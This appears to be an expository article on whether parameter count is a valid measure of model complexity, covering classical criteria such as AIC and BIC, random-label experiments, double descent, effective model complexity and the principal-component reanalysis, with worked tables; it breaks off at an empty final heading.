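# Is the Number of Parameters a Valid Measure of Model Complexity? Overparameterized Models and the Proposed Replacements

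## What does it mean to measure a model's complexity, and why count parameters?

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means setting them so that the formula fits a collection of examples. A straight line through a scatter of points has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, while a large neural network can have billions. Model complexity loosely means how elaborate a pattern the formula can follow or, once trained, does follow. It matters because a formula flexible enough to follow any pattern will also fit chance features of the particular sample it was trained on. For decades, the usual measure of complexity was the number of parameters. Doubts about this measure grew when overparameterized models, which have more parameters than training examples, turned out to predict well even after fitting their training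 data exactly.

### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

Each training example pairs an input with a label, the quantity to predict. In the standard setup, the label equals an unknown true function of the input plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training error is the average squared difference between predictions and labels over the n training examples. Test error is the expected squared difference on new examples, and the generalization gap is test error minus training error. A model overfits when it lowers its training error by fitting the noise and predicts new data less well as a result.

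Test error has three sources, which Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, write as a sum:

expected test error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

If we drew many training sets and fit the model to each, bias would be the distance between the average of the fitted functions and the true function, and variance would be the scatter of the fits around that average. The irreducible error, σ², comes from noise in the new labels, which no model can predict.

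Polynomial fitting shows how the terms trade off. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, so raising the degree adds parameters one at a time. Take 20 points, noise of variance 1 and a true curve that is a cubic, and suppose that the best constant misses the cubic by a mean squared distance of 5 and the best straight line by 2. Fitting by least squares, which picks the coefficients with the lowest training error, then gives these averages, with the new labels drawn at the same 20 inputs:

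| Degree | Parameters | Squared bias | Variance | Training error | Error on new labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 6.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 3.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Training error only falls as the degree increases. Error on new labels falls at first, as extra terms reduce bias, then rises as they add variance, which produces the U-shaped curve in textbooks. Choosing the degree by training error alone would always select the largest one available, and *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) used this problem to motivate a penalty on size. The polynomial of degree 19 passes through all 20 points, including their noise. This exact fit is called interpolation, and the smallest model size that allows it is the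 interpolation threshold, here p = n, where p is the number of parameters. The U-shaped curve describes models below this threshold. Beyond it, test error can fall again, a pattern called double descent.

### Why the count worked in least squares

The gap in the table is exactly proportional to the number of parameters because of the geometry of least squares. With p linearly independent features, the fitted values are always a weighted sum of the p feature columns. These sums form a p-dimensional flat subspace of the n-dimensional space of all possible label lists, and least squares finds the point in that subspace nearest to the observed labels. The noise in the labels has an average squared length of σ² along each of n perpendicular directions. The fit absorbs the noise along the p directions inside the subspace and leaves the rest as residual, so the training error is σ²p/n below the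 noise level. New labels at the same inputs have independent noise, so the old noise in the fit raises the error on them to σ²p/n above the noise level. The gap between the two errors is therefore 2σ²p/n. Bias raises both errors equally, so it doesn't change the gap.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the same figure and note that it is exact. It does not depend on the scale of the features, how strongly they correlate or the shape of the true function. For this method, p is the only property of the model that affects the gap. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, accordingly assign the fit exactly p degrees of freedom. This is a special case of a definition, associated with the statistician Bradley Efron, that also covers other fitting methods.

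All of this concerns fixed-X error, meaning error on new labels at the training inputs. Most uses of a model involve random-X error, where the inputs are new as well. There the gap is larger. For Gaussian features, a linear true function and p below n − 1, Rosset and Tibshirani give it as

(σ²p/n) × (2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1))

A simple noise-fitting example illustrates the difference. It has n = 100 training examples, p independent standard Gaussian features, and labels that are pure noise with variance 1, so any pattern the model learns is overfitting. With 50 parameters, the fixed-X gap is 1.0 and the random-X gap is about 1.5. With 90 parameters, they are 1.8 and 10.9. The random-X gap is no longer proportional to p, but p, n and σ² still determine it. These three quantities are not always enough, even below the threshold. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 features, Rosset and Tibshirani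 found that their theory was accurate for Gaussian and uniform features but underestimated the extra variance at new inputs when the features had heavy tails.

### Cp, AIC and BIC

If training error is too low by a known amount, an analyst can add the amount back and compare models on the corrected figure. This is the idea of the Cp statistic, which Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, discussed for regressions whose inputs are fixed in advance and not sampled. With RSS for the sum of squared training residuals,

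Cp = RSS/n + 2σ²p/n

Mallows's own scaling, RSS/σ² + 2p − n, ranks models identically and has the pleasant property that a model without bias scores about p.

The Akaike information criterion, AIC, carries the same kind of correction over to any model that assigns probabilities to data. Akaike, in *A New Look at the Statistical Model Identification*, defined it in 1974 as

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

where L is the maximum likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the best-fitting parameter values. The model with the lowest score wins. In linear regression AIC and Cp select the same set of features, as *Automated Model Selection for Generalized Linear Models* (2024) points out. Akaike's p is the number of "independently adjusted parameters", and the adverb matters: two parameters that enter a formula only through their sum count as one.

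Schwarz started from a different question, namely which model is most probable given the data. Answering it means averaging the likelihood over all parameter values instead of taking its maximum. As n grows, the peak of the likelihood narrows in proportion to 1/√n along each parameter's direction, so each parameter pulls the logarithm of the average down by ½ log n. Doubling and changing sign gives the Bayesian information criterion:

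BIC = −2 log L + p log n

The prior beliefs about the parameters affect only terms that stay bounded as n grows, so BIC omits those terms. It still assumes that the likelihood curves downward in every parameter direction, which the family of models in Schwarz's proof guarantees. BIC's penalty per parameter is log n and AIC's is 2, so BIC is stricter from 8 observations upward. At 100 observations, BIC's penalty is 4.6 per parameter.

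All three penalties are proportional to the number of parameters. According to *Estimator selection* (2016), the two proposed by Akaike and Schwarz rely heavily on the assumption that the number of candidate models and their dimensions stay bounded. A model that grows with its training set, or outgrows it, violates that assumption.

Mallows also worried about searching over subsets of features. The correction 2σ²p/n applies to features chosen before anyone looks at the labels. An analyst who tries many subsets and keeps the best will keep some features because they happen to match the noise, and the number of features kept does not reflect this. Mallows advised against automatically taking the subset with the lowest Cp, and calculated that for uncorrelated features this rule gives, in the worst case, 165% of the squared prediction error of a regression that keeps every feature. Even in classical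 regression, the parameter count alone can be misleading when the procedure is more complicated than a single least-squares fit.

### Capacity and learned complexity

A model's "complexity" can mean either its capacity or its learned complexity. Capacity is the complexity of the whole set of functions the model class can represent, whatever the training data. Learned complexity is the complexity of the one function that training produced. For example, the class of polynomials of degree up to 19 has high capacity, but if 20 labels happen to lie exactly on a straight line, least squares returns that line and sets all the higher coefficients to zero.

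One of learning theory's well-developed measures of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which applies to classes of yes-or-no classifiers. It is the largest number of points that can be placed so that the class contains a classifier for every possible labelling of them. Straight lines in the plane, with one side meaning yes and the other no, can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle. No arrangement of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3, which is also the number of coefficients in the line's equation. When the VC dimension is small compared with n, a theorem guarantees that with high probability every classifier in the class has a test error close to its training error. Versions of this theorem for neural networks depend partly on the number of weights.

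Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels on a given set of inputs. We assign each input a label of +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, find the function in the class whose outputs best match the labels, and record the average product of output and label. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of this best score over many random labelings. For classifiers with outputs of ±1, it equals 1 if the class can reproduce every labeling and is near 0 if the class can do little better than chance. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the given inputs, but it is still a property of the class because it doesn't use the actual training labels.

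Patil and colleagues use ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, to show that measures such as Rademacher complexity leave out how a model is fitted. A linear model has the same Rademacher complexity whether it is fitted with plain least squares or a strong ridge penalty, but the ridge fit follows the training labels much less closely and has fewer degrees of freedom.

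The parameter count originated as a measure of capacity. Dar and colleagues describe it as an intuitive measure of the worst-case capacity of a class, and a tight one when nothing more is known about the data or the true function. In ordinary least squares, it could also measure learned complexity, because that method always uses its full capacity, fitting the noise in all p directions. This no longer holds with a penalty such as ridge, or with a training procedure that selects a particular fit from many exact ones. One number may then be unable to describe both the class and the learned function, and Dar and colleagues regard the right definition of learned complexity as largely an open question. Part of the difficulty is that some candidate measures depend only on the learned function, while degrees of freedom also depend on how the fit would have changed if the labels had been different.

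### What to ask of a replacement

A new measure should first agree with the parameter count, p, in ordinary least squares, where p is exactly right. Any disagreement there would need a strong justification. A measure in different units, such as the norm of the parameter vector, might be acceptable if some conversion made it agree with p.

A complexity measure should also distinguish between models that all interpolate the training data. Training error can't distinguish them because it is zero for all of them, yet they can differ enormously between the training points. Patil and colleagues contrast well-behaved interpolators, which are smooth between the data points, with wild ones. A measure that gives both the same score is of little use for overparameterized models.

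A complexity measure also has to be computable, at least approximately, for models people actually train. The length of the shortest program that reproduces a function is an appealing definition of its complexity, but no algorithm can calculate it in general.

Finally, the measure must predict the generalization gap without being defined from it. A measure that only converts the observed gap to another scale will track the gap perfectly and may be a convenient way to report it. However, it cannot explain why the gap is large or small, and it cannot be computed until someone has measured or estimated the test error.

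A measure that met all four demands would still not measure how well a model predicts. Test error is training error plus the gap, and complexity concerns only the gap. In the polynomial table, the constant function has the fewest parameters and the smallest gap, 0.10, so its training error is a good estimate of its error on new labels. But that error, 6.05, is also the largest in the table, and the function's predictions are wrong nearly everywhere.

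## Where does counting parameters go wrong?

### One parameter can fit any labels

The parameter count can misjudge capacity even when a model has only one parameter. Take the classifiers

h(x) = sign(sin(wx))

on the number line, which output +1 where a sine wave is positive and −1 where it is negative. The only parameter, w, sets how fast the wave oscillates. Lines in the plane have three coefficients and a VC dimension of 3, so a reader might expect a VC dimension of about 1 here. In fact it is infinite: for every m, there are m points that the family can label in all 2^m ways.

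Czech Technical University's *Seminar* (2025) sets the proof as an exercise. Place the points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any desired labels, let bᵢ be 1 if the i-th label is −1 and 0 if it is +1, and choose

w = π(1 + 10b₁ + 100b₂ + … + 10^m bₘ)

The labels −1, +1, −1, for example, give w = 1011π. At x = 0.1 the sine's argument is 101.1π. Sine repeats every 2π, so the result equals sin(1.1π), which is negative. At 0.01 the argument is 10.11π, equivalent to 0.11π, and the sine is positive. At 0.001 it is 1.011π and the sine is negative again. In general, multiplying w/π by the i-th point moves the digit bᵢ into the units place. The digits to its left add whole cycles, which don't change the sine, and the digits to its right are too small to change the sign. If bᵢ is 1, it adds half a cycle and makes the sine negative.

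*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) extends the trick to numerical data. A smooth formula with one adjustable number reproduces drawings of animals, small colour images and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". To store 1,000 values at 8 bits each, the number must be about 8,000 bits long, or 2,400 decimal digits. The formula only reads the data back out of those digits, and Boué shows that it predicts nothing beyond the stored data.

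Both constructions depend on unlimited precision. A parameter stored in 32 bits has at most 2³² possible values, so on a computer the sine family contains at most 2³² classifiers and cannot produce every labelling of more than 32 points. By the same argument, a model with p such parameters has a VC dimension of at most 32p. The sine family is therefore not evidence that a small practical network could memorize a large dataset. It does show that a parameter count means little unless we also know how much information each parameter holds and how the formula uses it.

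A model can also have many parameters but little flexibility. If we write each of a line's three coefficients as the sum of a billion parameters, the model has three billion parameters but still a VC dimension of 3. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude more generally that a set of parameters is one of many ways to describe a family of functions, and the number of parameters need not match the family's flexibility.

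### The same networks on true and random labels

These examples are contrived, but there is also evidence that counting parameters goes wrong for ordinary models. The best-known evidence comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with random ones, keeping the architecture, the number of parameters and the training settings the same. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a few examples at a time.

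All four networks below reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. These runs used no explicit regularization, which is any measure added to limit overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
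| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The Inception network thus has a generalization gap of about 14 percentage points on the true labels and 90 on the random ones, with the same number of parameters and training examples. No formula that uses only those two numbers can predict both gaps. The parameter count also fails to rank the architectures correctly. The three-layer plain network has only 5% more parameters than Inception, but its gap on the true labels is 48 points.

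Part of the explanation is that all these networks are far larger than memorization requires. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random labels also rule out a capacity explanation based on the functions SGD can reach. On this explanation, SGD can reach only a small part of what a network could represent, so the effective class is much simpler than the parameter count suggests. If the reachable class were simple, classical theory would guarantee similar training and test accuracy for any labels. Test accuracy on random labels is bound to be about 10%, so training accuracy would have to be low too, but it was nearly 100%.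 The networks' Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bound on the gap between training and test accuracy useless.

Explicit regularization also can't be the main reason why a larger Inception network generalized on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. With all explicit regularizers off, Zhang and colleagues still got 59.8% test accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%. The same network fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels. Turning all the regularizers on raised test accuracy to 77.8%.

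None of this contradicts the theorems of classical learning theory. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, the theorems guarantee a small gap for a class of low capacity, and a class of high capacity merely lacks that guarantee. The experiment leaves open whether training finds a simpler function for true labels than for random ones. The parameter count can't be used to compare the learned complexity of the two functions, because it is the same for both.

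### Double descent

Zhang and colleagues held the size of each network fixed, but Belkin, Hsu and colleagues varied it in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) and plotted test error on both sides of the interpolation threshold. Their cleanest experiment used random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly chosen frequencies. Training sets only the weights on the waves, so the model is a linear regression in which the experimenter can choose the number of features. They fitted it to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

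Test error first followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had only just enough features to fit the training data and could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. It was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent and also saw it with other datasets and methods.

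For a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The threshold was the number of images times the number of classes because the network had to match ten output values for each image. This part of the evidence is weaker because networks below the threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller network, while those above it started from random weights. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) suggests that this switch may have produced the second descent on MNIST, but it also found double descent on CIFAR images when the starting scheme stayed the same throughout. Another reanalysis, discussed in the next section, criticizes some of the curves for mixing two kinds of parameter.

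In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested modern networks on a larger scale. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image network, and trained each version for up to 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. With 15% of the CIFAR-10 labels deliberately wrong, test error peaked when the network was just wide enough to fit the training set. With clean labels, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

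The peak moved to wider networks, which have more parameters, when Nakkiran and colleagues added wrong labels, used more training images or altered the images at random during training. Each change makes the training set harder to fit, so the network must be larger to reach the threshold.

"Deep Double Descent" also reports double descent over training time. In a large network trained on noisy labels, test error fell, rose around the time the network began to fit the labels exactly, and then fell again. The parameter count stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain these changes. The same is true of grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has levelled off.

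More training data could even make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate from German to English. For some model sizes, a model trained on 18,000 examples had a higher test loss than one trained on 4,000. The extra data generally lowered the curve of test loss against model size, but it also moved the curve's peak toward larger models, to sizes that had previously been past it.

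Practitioners seldom see such peaks. Many stop training once the error on held-out data stops improving, before the model has fitted the noise. In most of Nakkiran and colleagues' settings, stopping at the best moment removed the peak, although it remained in ResNets on clean CIFAR-100 data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such training practices may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent. The case against the parameter count does not depend on the peak, however, because the random-label experiment keeps the model's size fixed.

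### Effective model complexity

To cover all these cases with one rule, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity (EMC). It is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error:

EMC = the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, which the paper sets to 0.1. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training, and the examples come with their actual labels, so longer training raises EMC and noisier labels lower it. Neither change affects VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, so those measures could not have predicted where the peaks in test error moved.

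Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that any change that raises EMC should lower test error if EMC is well below or well above n, but may lower or raise it if EMC is close to n. They call the hypothesis informal because they lack a principled way to choose ε, a definition of "well below" and "well above", and an account of what determines the width of the critical zone around n.

EMC is a better guide than p to the location of the peak, but it measures how much a procedure can fit and gives little information about the function it has learned. The Inception network fitted all 50,000 images with both true and random labels, so its EMC was at least 50,000 in both cases, but its gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The hypothesis also concerns only the direction in which test error moves, not its size. Above the threshold, it associates higher complexity with lower error,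 so EMC cannot serve as a penalty as p did in AIC. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports evidence from CIFAR-10 that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions at unseen inputs, which a measure of fitting ability cannot detect.

### The noise-fitting example

Double descent can occur without a neural network or real data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and for the linear model the whole curve can be worked out by hand.

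The earlier noise-fitting example has 100 training examples, standard Gaussian features and labels of pure noise. The best possible prediction is zero everywhere, and its test error is the noise variance, 1. Any test error above 1 is excess test error, caused by fitting noise.

Up to p = 100, least squares has a single solution. Beyond that, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly, and the example uses the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest Euclidean length. For instance, if the only training input is (1, 2) and its label is 5, the coefficients (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit, but their lengths are 5 and about 2.24. The vector (1, 2) is the minimum-norm solution because it is a multiple of the training input. In general, the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every other exact fit adds a component perpendicular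 to all of those inputs, which makes the vector longer without changing the training predictions.

Zhang and colleagues point out that SGD reaches this solution without any penalty on length. In a linear model, each step adds a multiple of one training input to the coefficients, so if the coefficients start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the inputs.

The excess test error follows in three steps. Write X for the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs.

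1. The true coefficients are zero and the features of a new input are independent with variance 1. The mean squared prediction at a new input is therefore the squared length of the fitted coefficient vector, and its average over training sets is the excess test error.

2. Averaged over the noise in the labels, that squared length is the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ when p is above n, and of (XᵀX)⁻¹ when p is below n.

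3. For p above n, the i-th diagonal entry is 1 divided by the squared distance from the i-th input to the subspace spanned by the other n − 1 inputs. There are p − n + 1 directions perpendicular to that subspace, so the squared distance is a sum of k = p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussian variables. The reciprocal of such a sum has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is above 2 and an infinite mean otherwise. Each of the n entries thus averages 1/(p − n − 1). For p below n, the same argument applies to the p columns of X, with n and p exchanged.

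The result is

excess test error = p/(n − p − 1) for p below n − 1

excess test error = n/(p − n − 1) for p above n + 1

and infinity in between, at p = 99, 100 and 101. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove both formulas as part of a more general theorem. At the five sizes of the example they give:

| Parameters | Training error | Excess test error | Test error | Generalization gap |
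|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The models with 50 and 200 parameters overfit equally when measured by excess test error, although AIC's penalty is four times as large for the second. Their gaps between training and test error differ only because the smaller model still has some training error. The model with 1,000 parameters fits every noisy label exactly but predicts almost as well as if it had ignored them. EMC does no better than the parameter count here, because it equals p when ε is close to zero. This is because p features can fit p examples exactly and generally no more.

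Fitting all that noise does little damage at p = 1000 because, with so many features, the training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, and the model can fit each label nearly independently of the rest. Fitting one label of typical size 1 takes a coefficient vector with a squared length of about 1/1000. For a hundred labels, the squared lengths add up to about 0.1, close to the exact value of 0.11. The fitted function passes through every label but stays near zero at almost all new inputs. Whether interpolation is this harmless on less uniform data depends on how the features vary together. Researchers study this question under the name "benign overfitting".

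The formula also reproduces the increase in test error from extra data. With 110 parameters and 50 examples, the excess test error is 50/59, or 0.85. Doubling the examples to 100 raises it to 11.1.

### Adding something to learn

A model that learns nothing from noise may also learn nothing from signal. We can check this by making the labels a linear function of the features plus the same noise, with the true coefficients spread evenly over all p features and a total squared length of 1. Predicting zero everywhere now has an excess test error of 1 because it misses the whole signal.

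Below the threshold, the excess is the same as before, since least squares with every relevant feature has no bias. Above it, the training inputs span only n of the p dimensions. The minimum-norm solution recovers the part of the true coefficient vector inside that span, which holds a share n/p of its squared length on average, and sets the rest to zero. This adds a bias term:

excess test error = (1 − n/p) + n/(p − n − 1)

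At p = 200 the two terms are 0.50 and 1.01, for a total of 1.51. At p = 1000 they are 0.90 and 0.11, for a total of 1.01. Noise adds little to the larger model's error on new inputs, but the model misses 90% of the signal and does no better than predicting zero. The model with 50 parameters has almost the same excess, 1.02, but it captures the signal without bias and its excess is entirely variance. With signal and noise of equal size, the formula stays above 1 for every p beyond the threshold, so in this example the second descent never leads to a useful model.

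A model with more parameters than examples can have the lowest test error when the signal is strong and smaller models have to leave relevant features out. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider 40 examples, 100 relevant features and a signal with 25 times the variance of the noise. If the model uses a random subset of the features, its test error is lowest with all 100, at about 0.67 by their formula, compared with 1.04 for predicting zero. No subset of fewer than 40 features beats predicting zero. The result changes if the features differ in importance, with squared coefficients proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the analyst knows the order and adds the most important first. The best model then has about 14 features and a test error of 0.12, while using all 100 still gives 0.67. The classical advice to keep the model small is therefore right in the second case but not the first, and the number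 of parameters can't be used to tell which case applies.

### Why the peak occurs, and what the count leaves open beyond it

The peak comes from a nearly singular data matrix. When p is close to n, there is almost always some direction in coefficient space along which the training inputs barely vary. The labels still contain noise of ordinary size along that direction, and fitting it takes enormous coefficients. New inputs vary along it by an ordinary amount, so these coefficients produce extreme predictions. In the derivation, this appears as a tiny distance between one training input and the span of the others. Removing features helps because the model no longer has to match every label, and adding features helps because each new one gives the inputs another dimension in which to differ. A ridge penalty keeps the coefficients smaller, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu report that with the best choice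 of penalty, double descent disappears in this kind of regression.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a similar intuition for neural networks, though they regard the full mechanism as an open question. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even slightly noisy labels destroys its overall structure. Past the threshold, many models fit the training data, and SGD can find one that fits the noise and still predicts well on new data.

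In linear regression, the exact fits form a flat set of dimension p − n. With n = 100, this set is a single point at p = 100, 10-dimensional at p = 110 and 900-dimensional at p = 1000. For a given p, all exact fits have the same number of parameters, so we cannot tell from the count which one a training method will return or how well it will predict.

Changing only the starting point of training can change a model's test error. Suppose we run SGD on the pure-noise example with 1,000 parameters, but start from a random coefficient vector with a squared length of 10 instead of from zero. Training can only change the coefficients within the 100 dimensions that the inputs span, so the part of the starting vector in the other 900 dimensions doesn't change. That part has a squared length of 9 on average. The final model still fits all 100 labels exactly, but its excess test error is 9.11 instead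 of 0.11.

Classical theory explains little about this choice, because its guarantees apply to every function in the class that fits the data equally well. The newer explanation is typically that training selects the simplest of the exact fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling the chosen function "simple" explains nothing unless a theorem connects the property in question, such as a small norm or a short description, to good generalization. They know of no such theorem for the simplicity of individual functions.

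## Does double descent come from mixing two kinds of parameter?

A double descent curve plots test error against the number of parameters, as if every added parameter changed the model in the same way. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, dispute that assumption for the best-known curves outside deep learning. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and random Fourier features, again using 10,000 MNIST training images. They argue that the way of adding parameters changes partway along the axis in each experiment, and that the second descent begins at that change. When they added parameters in only one way at a time, test error never descended twice.

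### Trees and boosting

A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training label of the leaf an input ends up in. Its parameters are the leaf values. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, so going beyond that number of parameters requires more trees. Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow to at most 2,000 leaves, then kept that limit and averaged the predictions of up to 20 different trees.

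Curth and colleagues plotted the two steps separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves increased. Test error fell and then levelled off when they fixed the number of leaves and added trees, because averaging cancels some of each tree's overfitting. Double descent appears only when the end of the one-tree curve is joined to the start of the many-tree curve. When they began adding trees at a smaller number of leaves, the peak moved to that point, and when they began early enough, it disappeared.

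Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Belkin and colleagues used trees with 10 leaves and added rounds of boosting until the training error was close to zero. They then averaged a growing number of separately boosted models. Curth and colleagues again found that test error followed a U or an L shape as rounds were added, fell steadily as models were added, and peaked at the switch from adding rounds to adding models. They found the same pattern on two other image datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

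The argument is convincing for these two methods because the experimenters did change the procedure. Belkin and colleagues said so, and described the capacity axis for trees as "hybrid". A forest of 20 trees has about 20 times as many parameters as one of its trees, but the single tree could already fit the training data, and the other 19 smooth its predictions.

### Regression on n directions

Random Fourier features are a harder case because the experimenter seems only to add features. Curth and colleagues find the second kind of parameter in the minimum-norm solution. They prove that when p exceeds n, this solution makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on only n features, each a combination of the original p.

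1. Write the n × p matrix of training inputs as X = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The n columns of V are perpendicular directions in feature space. The diagonal entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly the training inputs vary along each direction.

2. Describe every input x by its n coordinates along these directions, b = Vᵀx. The training inputs then form a square matrix, B = XV = UΣ. This step makes no use of the labels.

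3. Solve Bc = y for the n coefficients in c, where y is the list of labels. There is exactly one solution.

4. Predict bᵀc for a new input. This equals xᵀ(Vc), so Vc is the equivalent vector of p coefficients. It fits every label, and it is a weighted sum of the training inputs because the columns of V are. Only the minimum-norm solution has both properties.

In the earlier example, the only training input is (1, 2), with the label 5, so there is a single direction, (0.447, 0.894). The input's coordinate along it is 2.236, so the fitted coefficient is 5/2.236, or 2.236. Multiplying the direction by this coefficient gives the minimum-norm solution, (1, 2). If we add a third feature with the value 2, the input becomes (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and the fitted coefficient becomes 5/3. The extra feature changes the direction and shortens the solution, but the model still fits only one coefficient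 to the label.

Up to p = n, each new feature adds a fitted coefficient. Beyond that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and further features only change the directions and the singular values. Curth and colleagues call the surplus "excess features" and say they give a model of fixed size a richer basis. On MNIST, they found that excess features raised the small singular values most, which made the fit less sensitive to label noise.

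In the noise-fitting example, the model fits 50 and 90 coefficients at the two smaller sizes, and 100 at each of the three larger ones. Its excess test error is the sum of 1/σᵢ² over the fitted directions, where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. Between p = 110 and p = 1000, the average of 1/σᵢ² falls from 1/9 to 1/899, so the excess error falls a hundredfold while the number of fitted coefficients stays at 100.

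"Richer" need not mean more informative, though. When the example includes a signal, the n directions capture a smaller share of it as p grows, so the second descent comes entirely from lower variance.

None of this affects predictions at the training inputs. An interpolating model returns the old labels there, so all interpolating models have the same fixed-X error, as Curth and colleagues prove. In the noise-fitting example, that error is 2 at p = 110, 200 and 1000. They suggest this is one reason statisticians, who mostly studied fixed inputs, did not come across double descent earlier.

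### Moving the peak in regression

If the number of fitted directions and the number of excess features are separate quantities, we should be able to vary them separately. Principal component regression lets us do this by running least squares on only the k directions along which the training inputs vary most. Keeping all the directions gives the minimum-norm solution again, apart from a detail about centering the data.

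Curth and colleagues added features and components together until they reached a chosen number of components, k, then added only features. Test error began its second descent at k, whatever value they chose. When k was small enough, there was no peak. They also produced several peaks, some beyond p = n, by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters. Some of these models never reached zero training error, so a second descent does not require interpolation.

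The same experiment works in the noise-fitting example with k = 50. All values in the last column except the first are approximations based on the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices.

| Parameters | Excess test error, all directions | Excess test error, 50 strongest directions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.32 |
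| 200 | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| 1000 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

With 50 directions, the error peaks at p = 50 and falls from there on, with no peak at p = 100. Training error stays at 0.5 throughout.

Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, reach a similar result for more realistic data. In their model, a small number d of hidden variables determines the label and drives the p measured features, each with its own noise. They derive the test error as n and p grow in a fixed ratio. Each direction in the regression adds variance to the test error in proportion to 1/s, where s is the variance of the training inputs along that direction. Near p = n, the weakest directions have s close to zero and cause the peak. If k, the number of components kept, is at most d, the regression leaves out the weak directions and their term in the error formula is exactly zero, while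 a larger k adds variance.

Principal component regression misses any signal in the directions it leaves out. For features of equal variance, *No double descent in PCA* (Gedon, 2023) gives the missed share of the signal as 1 − k/p, where k is the number of directions kept (up to n) and p is the number of features. In that case, keeping 50 directions with 1,000 features misses 95% of the signal. The method therefore suits data in which a few strong directions matter, and Huang, Hogg and Villar claim only that it avoids the divergence at p = n "for some data models".

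### Is the peak at p = n an artifact?

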